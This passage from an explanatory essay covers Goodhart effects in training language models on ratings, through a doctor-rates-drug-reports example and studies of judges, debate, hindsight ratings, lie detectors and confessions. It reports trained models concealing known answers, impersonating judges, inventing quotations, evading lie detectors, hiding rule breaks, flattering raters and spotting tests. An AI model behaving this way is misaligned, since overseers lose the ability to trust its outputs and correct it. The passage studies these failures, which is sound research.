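| Language model sees the full story | Repaired run (Llama 3.1): accuracy 49% → 72% | Not run |
| Language model sees only the opening | Not run | Original run (Llama 2): accuracy about 52% → 50%; ablation (Llama 3.1): accuracy near chance |

The most informative experiment would give the full story to the language model but not to the reward model, which could then score answers only on plausibility. The wrong choices in this version of QuALITY are the ones that attracted the most votes, so on some questions the false answer will be easier to defend. Training for approval would then reward the language model for giving that answer even when it could identify the correct one from the story.

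A researcher would need to find out what the model believes, for instance by repeatedly asking it neutral questions, as Ren and colleagues did. Suppose a model consistently answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when asked this way. After training, it argues for the wrong answer to 25 of those 70, but still answers all 70 correctly when asked neutrally. Those 25 wrong answers would count as concealment. False answers to the other 30 questions would be honest mistakes if the model consistently gave the same wrong answer when asked neutrally, and bluffing if it didn't. Because training could also change the neutral answers, the researcher should ask a pre-RLHF copy of the model the same questions.

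Human raters would have to judge reports from all four combinations, with the same language model and instructions for each. They should also judge reports from versions saved at several points during training. A causal effect could appear as soon as the model learned a persuasive habit. If approval and correctness first rose together and then diverged, that would suggest an extremal effect, which the existing comparison of results before and after training can't detect.

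For programs, the researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation to write a test that its own program would fail. If the model regularly succeeded, it was able to find the fault, though it might not have looked for one when it wrote the program. If it regularly failed, bluffing would be the more likely explanation.

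## Which improvements in raters reduce which effects

A reward model that can read the whole story is one kind of better rater, but there are others. The doctor from the drug trial could learn more statistics, take a free afternoon or read the full paper. An AI critic could point out faults in the report, or she could wait and see what happens to patients who take the drug. The developer could also ask her to rate the trained model's reports as well as the original model's, or give her a tool that reads the model's internal states. Judging by how each effect arises, these changes should help in different places:

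| Improvement | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expertise and time | Reduces it | Delays it | Reduces it | Reduces it somewhat |
| The full paper | Little change | Reduces it | Stops omissions from working | Reduces it somewhat |
| An AI critic or debate | Little change | Reduces it | Reduces it if the doctor checks the criticism | Reduces it unless the critic misleads her |
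| Rating after the consequences | May worsen it | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it unless the model controls what she learns |
| Fresh ratings of the trained model's reports | Little change | Corrects only the reward model | Corrects only the reward model | Little change |
| Access to internal states | Little change | Helps only if the model knows better | Helps only if the model knows better | Helps, or teaches evasion |

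### More expertise and time

Extra time should mostly remove slips, such as a skipped paragraph. Expertise removes mistakes that the doctor would repeat however long she read. Once she has learned the reweighting method, she can check a report that uses it, so the extremal effect begins only with statistics she still can't follow. Expertise also reduces the causal effect, because she will be less impressed by a phrase such as "hazard ratio".

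Researchers can test how a judge's ability matters by comparing AI judges of different sizes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with an AI judge's approval as the only reward. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows how often three judges from the same family accepted wrong solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

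| Size of the judge | False-approval rate before training | False-approval rate late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion parameters | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% |

The largest judge did far better than the others, but its false-approval rate still almost tripled. Training with the smallest of the three judges cut the model's accuracy on new problems from 33% to 9%, while training with the largest left it at 33%. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't detectably help this model either, though it raised the accuracy of a model three times the size by about 5 points. A more able judge therefore prevented the loss of accuracy in this experiment, but no judge clearly improved either model. Accuracy did not clearly rise before it fell, and Wang concludes that training exploited weaknesses the judges had from the start. This fits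 a causal effect better than an extremal one.

A judge's ability also limits what it can notice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI judges checked solutions to science problems for shortcuts that reached the right answer, and they missed shortcuts on problems they could not have solved themselves. The judges also differed in strictness. GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% of the same 300 solutions, while judges from Google and Anthropic each flagged about 26%.

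Adding AI judges is a poor substitute for using a better one, because averaging removes only independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of 83 errors that a specialized judging model made with high confidence.

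### Access to the full paper

A doctor who has the full paper can read the table of deaths even if the report doesn't mention it. This removes the advantage of leaving the table out, and so prevents the kind of deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues described.

In the example of yes-or-no questions about drug trials, the doctor's belief was right on 80% of trials when she read only abstracts, and keeping the best of 16 drafts lowered the share of true reports from 90% to 84%. If reading full papers made her right on 95% of trials, best-of-16 would instead raise the share of true reports to 96%. It breaks even when she is right on about 88% of trials, so a fairly modest improvement in her accuracy would be enough to make it useful.

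Even a model that always wrote what the rater believed would now be right 95% of the time, more often than when it answered for itself. The causal effect would be just as strong, because the model would still ignore the paper, but the rater's more accurate beliefs would make the effect less harmful.

Access alone may not be enough, because the doctor also needs time to find the table among forty pages and the skill to interpret it. Wen and colleagues' raters had the whole story but only three minutes to use it, and they approved most of the false answers the model gave after RLHF.

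### Critics and debate

An AI critic can point the doctor to the table she needs to open, so she doesn't have to search for it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and she picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models with more knowledge than their judges. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story but the judges couldn't. Over three rounds, the debaters made their case and could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers also tested consultancy, in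 which a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge questioned it.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | 89% (from an earlier study) | 92.5% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by drawing several arguments and keeping the one that another model expected to convince the judge. This optimization for approval made AI judges less accurate in consultancy, where only one side speaks. It made them more accurate in debate, where both sides speak, because greater persuasiveness helped models more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one.

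The judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, so some of the benefit came from the quotations rather than from the contest between the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) supports this reading, noting that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when judges can read the passage themselves.

People without privileged evidence have had more mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate made people more accurate about COVID-19 claims than a single AI adviser did, even when they held strong prior beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a false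 general belief about the subject. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The 16-point rise overstates this success. The debate group began below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would also have raised its average accuracy. Only the rise above 50% is informative, and people choosing between two answers were still wrong 42% of the time. Combining the votes of several judges raised accuracy to 62.5%, and weighting those votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

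How much a critic helps also depends on how people read. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to give useful help to human judges who can see the output of an AI system that they know is usually right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) added rhetorical strategies to debates to test whether they gave one side an advantage. The paper notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw.

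The effect of debate on accuracy varies widely among AI judges. When Carro and colleagues gave judges debates without first planting any belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop might be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. They used programming problems and logic puzzles, and let the critic decide whether to agree with the proposed answer. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, two conditions held:

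- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
- The judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely repeating them.

Where debate helped, the false-approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right answers about as often as before. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the conditions under which debate helped make sense for the doctor. Suppose a critic finds the fault in 80% of the false reports she would have approved, and she confirms it in 75% of those cases. She will then reject 60% of the false reports she would have approved. If she took the critic's word, she would reject 80%, but she would also reject true reports whenever the critic invented a fault.

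### When the critic learns too

A critic used in training has to keep finding faults while the model learns to avoid criticism. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such a critic at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions. The judge stayed fixed throughout. In one version, it read only the solution. In the other, Flash also learned to play a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution.

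Without the critic, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. The model began to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training nearly every solution had them. With the critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. The critic's 2-point advantage is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic. This matters more in practice, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

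The critic had to learn alongside the model. In preliminary tests, ready-made critics that stayed the same during training did no better than having no critic. We would expect this result from an adversarial effect, or from any effect in which training shifts the model toward whatever the critic misses.

But the critic can exploit the judge too. When it had no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began to bluff and make up quotations. A rebuttal from the model then restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not trained against the judge, so rebuttals may help mainly once a critic has learned to bluff.

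Kenton and colleagues think the players will probably exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. They tested only mathematics, where an argument's final number is either right or wrong. But a critic of the report on the drug trial could keep objecting to the word "saves", and the doctor would have no answer key to check the objections against.

### Rating after the consequences are known

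If a doctor rates a model's report on a drug after she has seen the outcome, the model gains less by persuading her, because the report can raise her expectations of the drug but can't change how many patients die.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised simulated customers. The chatbot could see the price and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer rated the chatbot only after deciding what to buy and after another model had simulated what happened next, such as the discovery that a television lacked the promised resolution.

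Liang and colleagues scored the true value of each purchase as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when $400 would have sufficed scored 0.8. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value fell below zero, as the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together, and a study with real users also favoured the hindsight version. Models trained only on shopping also did better on general tests of truthfulness after hindsight training, but did worse than the original model after ordinary RLHF.

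The method works even with simulated outcomes because the simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's description of the product. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation therefore give the chatbot no incentive to distort its advice. This is right about persuasion, but a model could still learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator treated the abstract as accurate, its simulated patients would live longer on the drug, and the report that the drug saves lives would get good ratings in hindsight too. The result is also easier to obtain for shopping than for medicine, because a television's resolution can be checked immediately.

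Real outcomes depend heavily on chance. In the drug trial, about 4% of patients died whether or not they took the drug. If the doctor judged the claim that the drug saves lives by whether her next patient survived, she would approve the claim about 96% of the time. Her judgments in hindsight would be no better than her predictably mistaken ones unless she could compare many patients who took the drug with many who didn't. She also can't see every outcome. If a false report persuades her not to prescribe a good drug, she won't see the patients it would have saved.

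### Fresh ratings of the trained model's reports

People usually rate reports before training begins, but Elasky and colleagues point out that training then moves the model away from the reports they rated. The developer can pause training from time to time, have the doctor rate the model's current reports, and retrain the reward model.

This works well against flukes in the reward model. Suppose the reward model favours the phrase "hazard ratio" by chance, and after some training 60% of the model's reports contain it. If the developer draws two reports at random, there is a 48% chance that exactly one contains the phrase (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a fresh set of 1,000 comparisons would include about 480 that test it. If the doctor is indifferent to the phrase, she will typically prefer the report containing it in about 48% to 52% of those comparisons, and the new reward model will stop favouring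 it.

If the developer waits until 99% of reports contain the phrase, only about 20 comparisons in 1,000 will be between a report with the phrase and one without it. Pairing new reports with ones from the original model would help, although the two will also differ in many other ways.

New ratings can't correct the doctor's own mistakes, such as trusting citations she hasn't checked. Someone has to check the reports another way, for instance by opening the cited papers. If a model adapts to its rater, each round of ratings may also just change the model's tactic. Williams and colleagues' booking model, for example, stopped lying and began to discourage bookings.

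Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working at higher levels of capability than updates to the reward model would, because debate helps the judge by using the trained model's own abilities. They did not compare the two methods.

### Lie detectors in training

A tool that reads the model's internal states could, in principle, show the doctor when a report contradicts information represented inside the model, however persuasive the report is. But if the tool affects the ratings, it becomes part of the proxy, and training can lead the model to exploit the tool's mistakes as well as the doctor's.

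Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, examined when this happens. They built a set of 65,000 examples in which a model has some information, such as a record of a company's mistake, and a user asks about it. Each example has a truthful reply and one that contradicts the information. They trained a lie detector on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the examples, and then let it influence simulated raters, who gave these rewards:

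- A lie that the detector missed earned 2 points.
- A truthful reply earned 1 point.
- A lie that the detector caught earned −1 point.

If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model lies without regard to it, the average lie earns

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

A lie earns more on average than the 1 point for the truth only if t, the detector's chance of catching it, is below one third. With a detector that catches 57% of lies, the average lie earns about 0.3 points, so a model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should have learned to be honest.

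| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of lies in the trained model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies | 57% | 93% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies | 95% | 8% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of replies | 82% | 15% |

Reinforcement learning produced much worse results than the detector's average error suggests, because the model could try many replies and repeat the kinds that escaped detection. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained model lied in the great majority of its replies and nearly always escaped detection. As with the doctor, the detector's worst-case error was larger than its average error.

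A model that learned from fixed pairs could not experiment, and it lied in fewer than 25% of replies at realistic levels of detection. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty on KL divergence from an honest starting model reduced lying towards zero, while under a weak penalty about 90% of replies were undetected lies. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

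Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in training only if they catch more than 90% of lies, and combining them with training methods that limit experimentation, a strong KL penalty and a separate detector that has no part in training. They acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to evade the detector, because undetected lies get the highest reward. They tested only small models that already had honesty training, and are unsure whether the results hold for larger ones. Lies are easier to detect in larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

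The detector can help only when the model has the right information, as it always did here, and not when the model has misread the table of deaths or is bluffing.

### Rewarding a separate confession

Another way to find out what the model knows is to ask it, and to reward its reply separately from its main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) introduced an early version of this method. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did so. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting that the main answer was false doesn't reduce the reward that answer earned.

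The confession needs a judge too, and this judge can also make mistakes. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, don't assume otherwise. They assume that an honest confession is easier to verify than a false one is to pass off. Honesty earns more if

chance that the judge accepts a true admission > chance that the judge accepts a false denial

This seems plausible when an admission points to its own evidence. Suppose the model reports that a drug saves lives, then admits that the paper's table of deaths shows otherwise. A doctor with the full paper might accept this admission 95% of the time and a denial 50% of the time. With only the abstract, she might accept the admission 40% of the time and the denial 80% of the time, and training would then teach the model to deny that the table contradicts its report. So confessions can be easier to judge, but the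 judge still needs evidence.

OpenAI tested confessions with a weak judge. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to put the prescribed number after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures. The same judge rewarded the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. In OpenAI's stress tests, models broke a rule and then hid it in 4.4% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*.

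The experiment is good evidence that training can corrupt a model's answer without corrupting its confession about that answer. But a flaw in an advanced statistical argument may be harder to confirm than a wrong sentence length, even after someone points it out. Barak and colleagues also found that models more often failed to confess when they were confused than when they had misbehaved on purpose. Confessions therefore help most with latent knowledge and least with honest mistakes. They also don't correct the original answer, so the developer still has to act on them.

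### Whether raters can keep pace

One objection to all these improvements is that a better rater may only increase the amount of optimization needed before the ratings fail. The doctor who learns one statistical method will meet a report that uses another, and a model that can't fool this year's critic may fool it next year. Christiano and colleagues made much the same point about adding cameras to the vault. The usual reply is that raters only need to improve as fast as the models they judge, because a rater has to withstand only as much optimization as the developer uses.

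Suppose training makes the model write whatever the doctor believes about the yes-or-no trials. If the doctor is right on 95% of them, training raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 95%. If the next model is already right on 99%, the same training with the same doctor lowers its accuracy to 95%. To improve that model, she would have to be right on more than 99% of the trials.

AI critics and debaters are the best reason to think raters can keep up with stronger models, because the help they give can improve as the models do. However, Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticize. They also cite a study in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

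It is also unclear whether raters have to stay more capable than the model or only need to reach a certain level of ability. Kenton and colleagues found that the same model fooled a weaker judge sooner, but this doesn't separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its lead over the model. Wang compared pairs chosen to separate the two. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger relative lead over a 0.5-billion-parameter model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over a 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the lead were what mattered, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, half of the additional wrong answers got past the smaller judge about 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that a judge's own ability matters more than its lead, which would support the reply. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to rule out the lead as the explanation.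 In nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas the objection is mainly about judges weaker than the model.

Deciding between the objection and the reply would require the same measurements on several generations of models and raters:

1. Researchers pair each model with each rater, including older raters with newer models, so that they can separate the rater's ability from its lead.
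2. They optimize each model against each rater at several strengths, including those that developers actually use.
3. At each strength, they record the share of true reports and the false-approval rate. Testing only untrained models would be misleading, since Wang's best judge approved 16% of wrong solutions before training and 47% after it.
4. They find the strength at which the share of true reports peaks.

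The reply holds for those questions if the peak stays beyond the optimization strengths in use as models and raters improve together. If the peak moves closer to those strengths with each generation, or the false-approval rate after training keeps rising, raters are falling behind the models.

The test also has to use questions that raters can't settle at the time. Otherwise it would cover only cases in which raters have already kept pace. Suitable examples would be mathematical claims that a computer later proves or refutes, and programs whose faults are discovered in use.

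## Telling the four effects apart, and objections to the taxonomy

When a false report gets a high rating, a developer can't tell from the rating alone which effect caused it. The doctor may have made a careless mistake, or the report may be of a kind she can't judge. It may have a feature she likes, or the model may have tailored it to her. The developer can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

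Suppose a developer does this with 400 drug trials. The model reads each paper in full and reports whether the drug saves lives. The doctor reads only the abstract and rates the model's report from 0 to 10. Specialists have worked out the true answers. All the numbers here are invented.

| Effect | What the developer changes | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The rater of the chosen reports | Their lead over random drafts shrinks |
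| Extremal | The optimization strength | Truthfulness rises, then falls as selection reaches reports the doctor judges worse |
| Causal | One feature, with the claim fixed | The rating moves, and optimization has made the feature more common |
| Adversarial | What the model believes about the rater | The model's answers change to suit the rater |

### Fresh raters for the chosen reports

The doctor gives the best of 16 drafts 8.4 on average and a randomly chosen draft 5.8, a lead of 2.6 points. A second doctor, who had no part in the selection, gives the same drafts 6.6 and 5.2, a lead of 1.4. The 1.2-point difference between the leads came from errors in the first doctor's scores that the second doctor doesn't share, which confirms a regressional effect.

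The developer needs the random drafts because a new rater may be stricter than the first. Without them, the whole fall from 8.4 to 6.6 would look like an effect of selection, although the second doctor also rated ordinary drafts 0.6 lower. A pilot study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), shows how much a change of judge can matter. A stronger Claude model found many more added claims than a weaker one had in the same answers. Under the stronger judge, one model's lead over another on the study's accuracy measure fell from 0.10 to −0.02. Both judges came from the same model family, so they may still have shared errors.

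The developer could also ask the first doctor to rate the reports again some weeks later. If the lead is now 1.7, then 0.9 of the missing 1.2 points came from temporary lapses and 0.3 from lasting preferences that the second doctor doesn't share. Training can exploit only the lasting preferences.

This test can't show that the remaining lead of 1.4 points reflects truth. Both doctors read the same abstracts, so they may be overrating the same reports.

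### More and less optimization

To look for an extremal effect, the developer keeps the doctor and varies the number of drafts.

| Drafts per question | Doctor's average rating of the winner | Winners that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 84% |
| 4 | 7.3 | 90% |
| 16 | 8.4 | 92% |
| 256 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 1,024 | 9.8 | 66% |

An extremal effect would produce this pattern, in which truthfulness rises and then falls while the ratings keep climbing. If truthfulness had fallen from the start, the doctor would more likely have preferred some kind of false report all along.

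But a rise and fall isn't enough to confirm an extremal effect. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the share of true reports rises from 90% with one draft to 95% with two, then falls to 84% with sixteen, although every draft is ordinary and the doctor judges them all the same way.

The developer therefore has to check whether the doctor is worse at judging the kind of report that wins under strong selection. Suppose most winners among 1,024 drafts cite more than twenty papers. The developer collects false reports with that many citations, whatever their ratings, and finds that the doctor approves 85% of them, compared with 20% of ordinary false reports. Together with the fall in the table, this would be good evidence of an extremal effect.

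Even if truthfulness hasn't fallen by 1,024 drafts, it may still fall with more. The test also requires knowing the true answers. A developer who doesn't know them could use a better rater's judgments instead, as Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model, but would then learn only where the two raters disagree.

### One feature at a time

For the causal test, the developer adds ten real but irrelevant citations to some reports and removes such citations from others. Different doctors rate the two versions, so none of them notices the change. Adding the citations raises the average rating by 1.2 points and removing them lowers it by the same amount, although neither edit changes the claim or whether it is true.

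This shows that citations influence the doctors. To confirm that training has exploited this influence, the developer also has to find that training made irrelevant citations more common. If it raised the share of reports with irrelevant citations from 12% to 70%, those citations account for about 0.7 points of the rise in ratings (0.58 × 1.2).

Researchers have built similar tests for reward models and AI judges:

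- *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response to neutralize its formatting, length or tone, and records whether the reward model now prefers the other response.
- *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The evidence is strongest if the score rises in the first case and falls in the second.
- *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) leaves the answer alone and changes what the judge sees beside it. AI judges rate the truthfulness of the same answer with and without sight of other responses.

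The developer can also change what the model reads. The model answers "yes" on 58% of trials when the doctor says she thinks the drug works, and on 37% when she says she doubts it. Her remark has influenced the answers, but this may be reasonable, since *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's opinion can be valid evidence.

Suppose the doctor is right on 80% of trials and her errors are independent of the model's. If the model is 90% sure that the answer is "no" and she says "yes", the odds on "no" fall from 9:1 to 9:4. "No" still has a 69% probability, so the model should keep its answer. If the model had been only 70% sure, the odds would fall from 7:3 to 7:12, and it should switch. Changed answers are therefore evidence of sycophancy mainly where the model was confident beforehand. They are stronger evidence if the model knows that the doctor has read only the abstract.

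A developer can test only the features that come to mind, and rewriting a report to change one of them may change others too.

### A different rater in the model's eyes

On 150 of the trials, the abstract suggests a benefit that the data on deaths don't support. The model answers "yes" on 34% of these trials when the developer tells it that a doctor with only the abstract will rate its report, and on 6% when the developer says that a statistician will read every table. The developer should count only the yes-or-no answers, because a good report may use different words for different readers.

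An innocent explanation is that mentioning a statistician made the model read more carefully. The developer can check this by asking it to copy out the number of deaths in both versions. If it copies correctly each time but still tells the doctor "yes", carelessness is no longer a good explanation, and the model appears to be predicting what each rater will accept.

On the strict definition, an adversarial effect also requires the model to have a goal that conflicts with the developer's. The developer can look for such a goal by telling the model that nobody will rate the report. If false answers stay near 6%, the model probably gives them to win approval. If they return to 34%, the model may have some other reason to promote the drug, or it may just repeat abstracts out of habit unless a statistician is mentioned.

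A negative result means little if the model suspects it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models recognized a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the users or the company's leadership instead. This is one reason they changed the models' beliefs by training them on documents. They also ran a control across 14 coding evaluations. As o3's training went on, it increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of other parties, but its responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it hadn't simply become more suggestible.

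Even planted beliefs can't be used to distinguish a model that seeks approval from one that seeks the truth if the supposed grader wants the truth, because both models would give the same answers.

### When nobody has the true answer

Measuring truthfulness at different optimization strengths requires knowing the correct answers, but the other tests can work without them. New ratings reveal errors that two raters don't share, and adding irrelevant citations can't change whether a claim is true. If the model tells the doctor "yes" and the statistician "no" about the same trial, one of those answers must be false, even if nobody knows which.

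But these tests can't show how accurate the ratings still are. If the doctors and the model share a misconception, fresh raters will confirm the rating and the model will give everyone the same answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* includes known-correct and known-wrong answers to check its rating scale. A developer can do the same with settled questions, though raters may do better on those than on the questions that matter.

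### A model that flatters everyone

Suppose the model begins every report by praising the doctor's question, whatever she thinks of the drug. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes such praise from agreement with a claim that contradicts the answer the model would otherwise give. A single sycophancy score would hide this difference. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) notes that two models can have the same score and fail for different reasons.

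Changing the doctor's stated opinion doesn't change this model's answers, so the model isn't agreeing with her to please her. Removing the praise lowers the ratings of its true and false reports alike by 0.7 points. The praise raises ratings without making the claims truer, which is a causal effect by the feature test.

However, Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy. Adding 0.7 to every rating changes neither the order of the ratings nor their correlation with truth. The doctor's ratings are still as useful for choosing among this model's reports, but they would mislead a developer who compared this model with an earlier one that didn't flatter. It seems best to call this a causal effect that distorts comparisons between models and does no other harm.

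The harm is greater if the praise is part of the answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that models mostly overpraise users' work. If the doctor submits her own mistaken summary of the trial and the model calls it excellent, the praise is itself false.

Nothing here suggests an adversarial effect, because a model needs no prediction about the rater to flatter everyone in the same way.

### A falsehood that everyone believes

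Now suppose the paper has a misprint, and its table gives 18 deaths on the drug instead of 81. The model and the doctor both believe the table. The model confidently reports that the drug saves lives, and the doctor gives the report a 9. Other doctors who read the paper agree. The model's answer stays the same whatever opinion the doctor states and whoever rates it.

If the model already gave this answer before any selection or training, the mistake isn't a Goodhart effect, because optimization didn't cause it. The developer needs a corrected table, and having a rater read the same paper more carefully wouldn't help.

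The same report could also arise in another way. Suppose the table is correct, and a copy of the model from before training answers "no" in 80% of its drafts. After training on ratings from doctors who trust the abstract, the model answers "yes" in 95% of its drafts and believes it, even when someone asks in neutral terms. Training has then produced the false belief, as in the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues describe. This is a causal effect, because the answer now depends on the doctors' opinion instead of on the deaths.

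*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* examines only questions where the model shows that it knows the right answer when asked neutrally. This is a sensible way to separate sycophancy from ignorance, but it excludes a model whose ignorance comes from training. To detect such ignorance, the developer has to compare the trained model with the earlier copy.

### Objections to the four categories

In the invented trials, all four tests gave positive results, and long lists of citations contributed to both the extremal and the causal effect. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effects "often occur together", but that defining them individually is still useful. A positive test therefore shows that one effect is present but doesn't rule out the others, and the sizes of the effects needn't add up to the total error.

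Readers on the forums that discuss Garrabrant's taxonomy have raised more basic objections, including that the regressional effect is hardly what Goodhart meant. If ratings differ from truth only by random error, a higher rating is as good a sign of truth at the top of the scale as in the middle. In the worked example with one doctor, each extra point of rating predicted half a point of truth across the whole scale. The correlation fell among the top-rated reports, but mainly because those reports differed less from one another. The measure was already imperfect before anyone used it as a target, and using it as one made it no worse.

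This seems historically accurate. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed". One suggested fix is to use Goodhart's name only for losses beyond those that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. But the regressional category is still useful to a developer, who would otherwise take the top scorer's inflated rating at face value.

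Another objection is that "adversarial" is too broad. If a model's goal is to promote the drug, the category covers both editing the file of ratings and writing a persuasive falsehood, although better file security would stop only the editing. Critics have also suggested separating incentives that reward a wrong outcome most from incentives that reward the right outcome most but mislead the model before it gets there. A doctor who gives her highest rating to an eloquent falsehood creates the first kind. A doctor who gives a fully proven answer 10, a confident guess 7 and an honest "unclear" 3 creates the second, because a model that can't yet prove its answer learns to guess.

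The third objection is that regressional, extremal and causal effects describe how a proxy and a goal are related, whereas an adversarial effect requires an agent with a goal. This difference makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. Manheim and Garrabrant's account supports this objection, since their agents do harm through the other effects. It would be clearer to ask separately how the rating diverged from the truth and whether the model brought this about in pursuit of a goal. A single report could then be classified as both causal and deliberate.

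### Agreement won through status

Keeping those questions separate helps with a puzzle in *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a forum post about people who treat agreement as a sign of good reasoning. In its example, a manager notices that others agree more when he stands up and speaks forcefully, concludes that he is communicating better, and does it more. The post classes this as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. The case looks regressional because the manager's status produces agreement unrelated to good reasoning, and because he isn't being hostile. It looks adversarial because his staff have a reason to pretend to agree.

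The same thing could happen if the model wrote "as any cardiologist knows" and the doctor deferred to it. If the phrase turns up by chance in one of sixteen drafts and that draft is chosen, the phrase has acted as noise and the effect looks regressional. If training puts the phrase into every report, the effect is causal. It is adversarial if the model has its own aim and uses the phrase only with doctors it expects to defer. The example doesn't specify which of these is happening, so the author's changes of mind are understandable.

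The post also treats an effect as regressional within the normal range of experience and extremal outside it. A reader replied that the two exclude each other, because a signal can't both fail immediately and keep working for a while. But random error continues after an extremal effect begins. In the example with one false report in 1,000, the winner's rating was inflated at every number of drafts, and the false report added further error when there were more drafts.

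### Weak and strong effects

A rival way to divide Goodhart effects is by what happens to the goal, as with the weak and strong effects of El-Mhamdi and Hoang. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four outcomes as selection on the metric becomes ever stricter:

- No Goodhart effect: the metric stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum.
- Benign: the correlation fades, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
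- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

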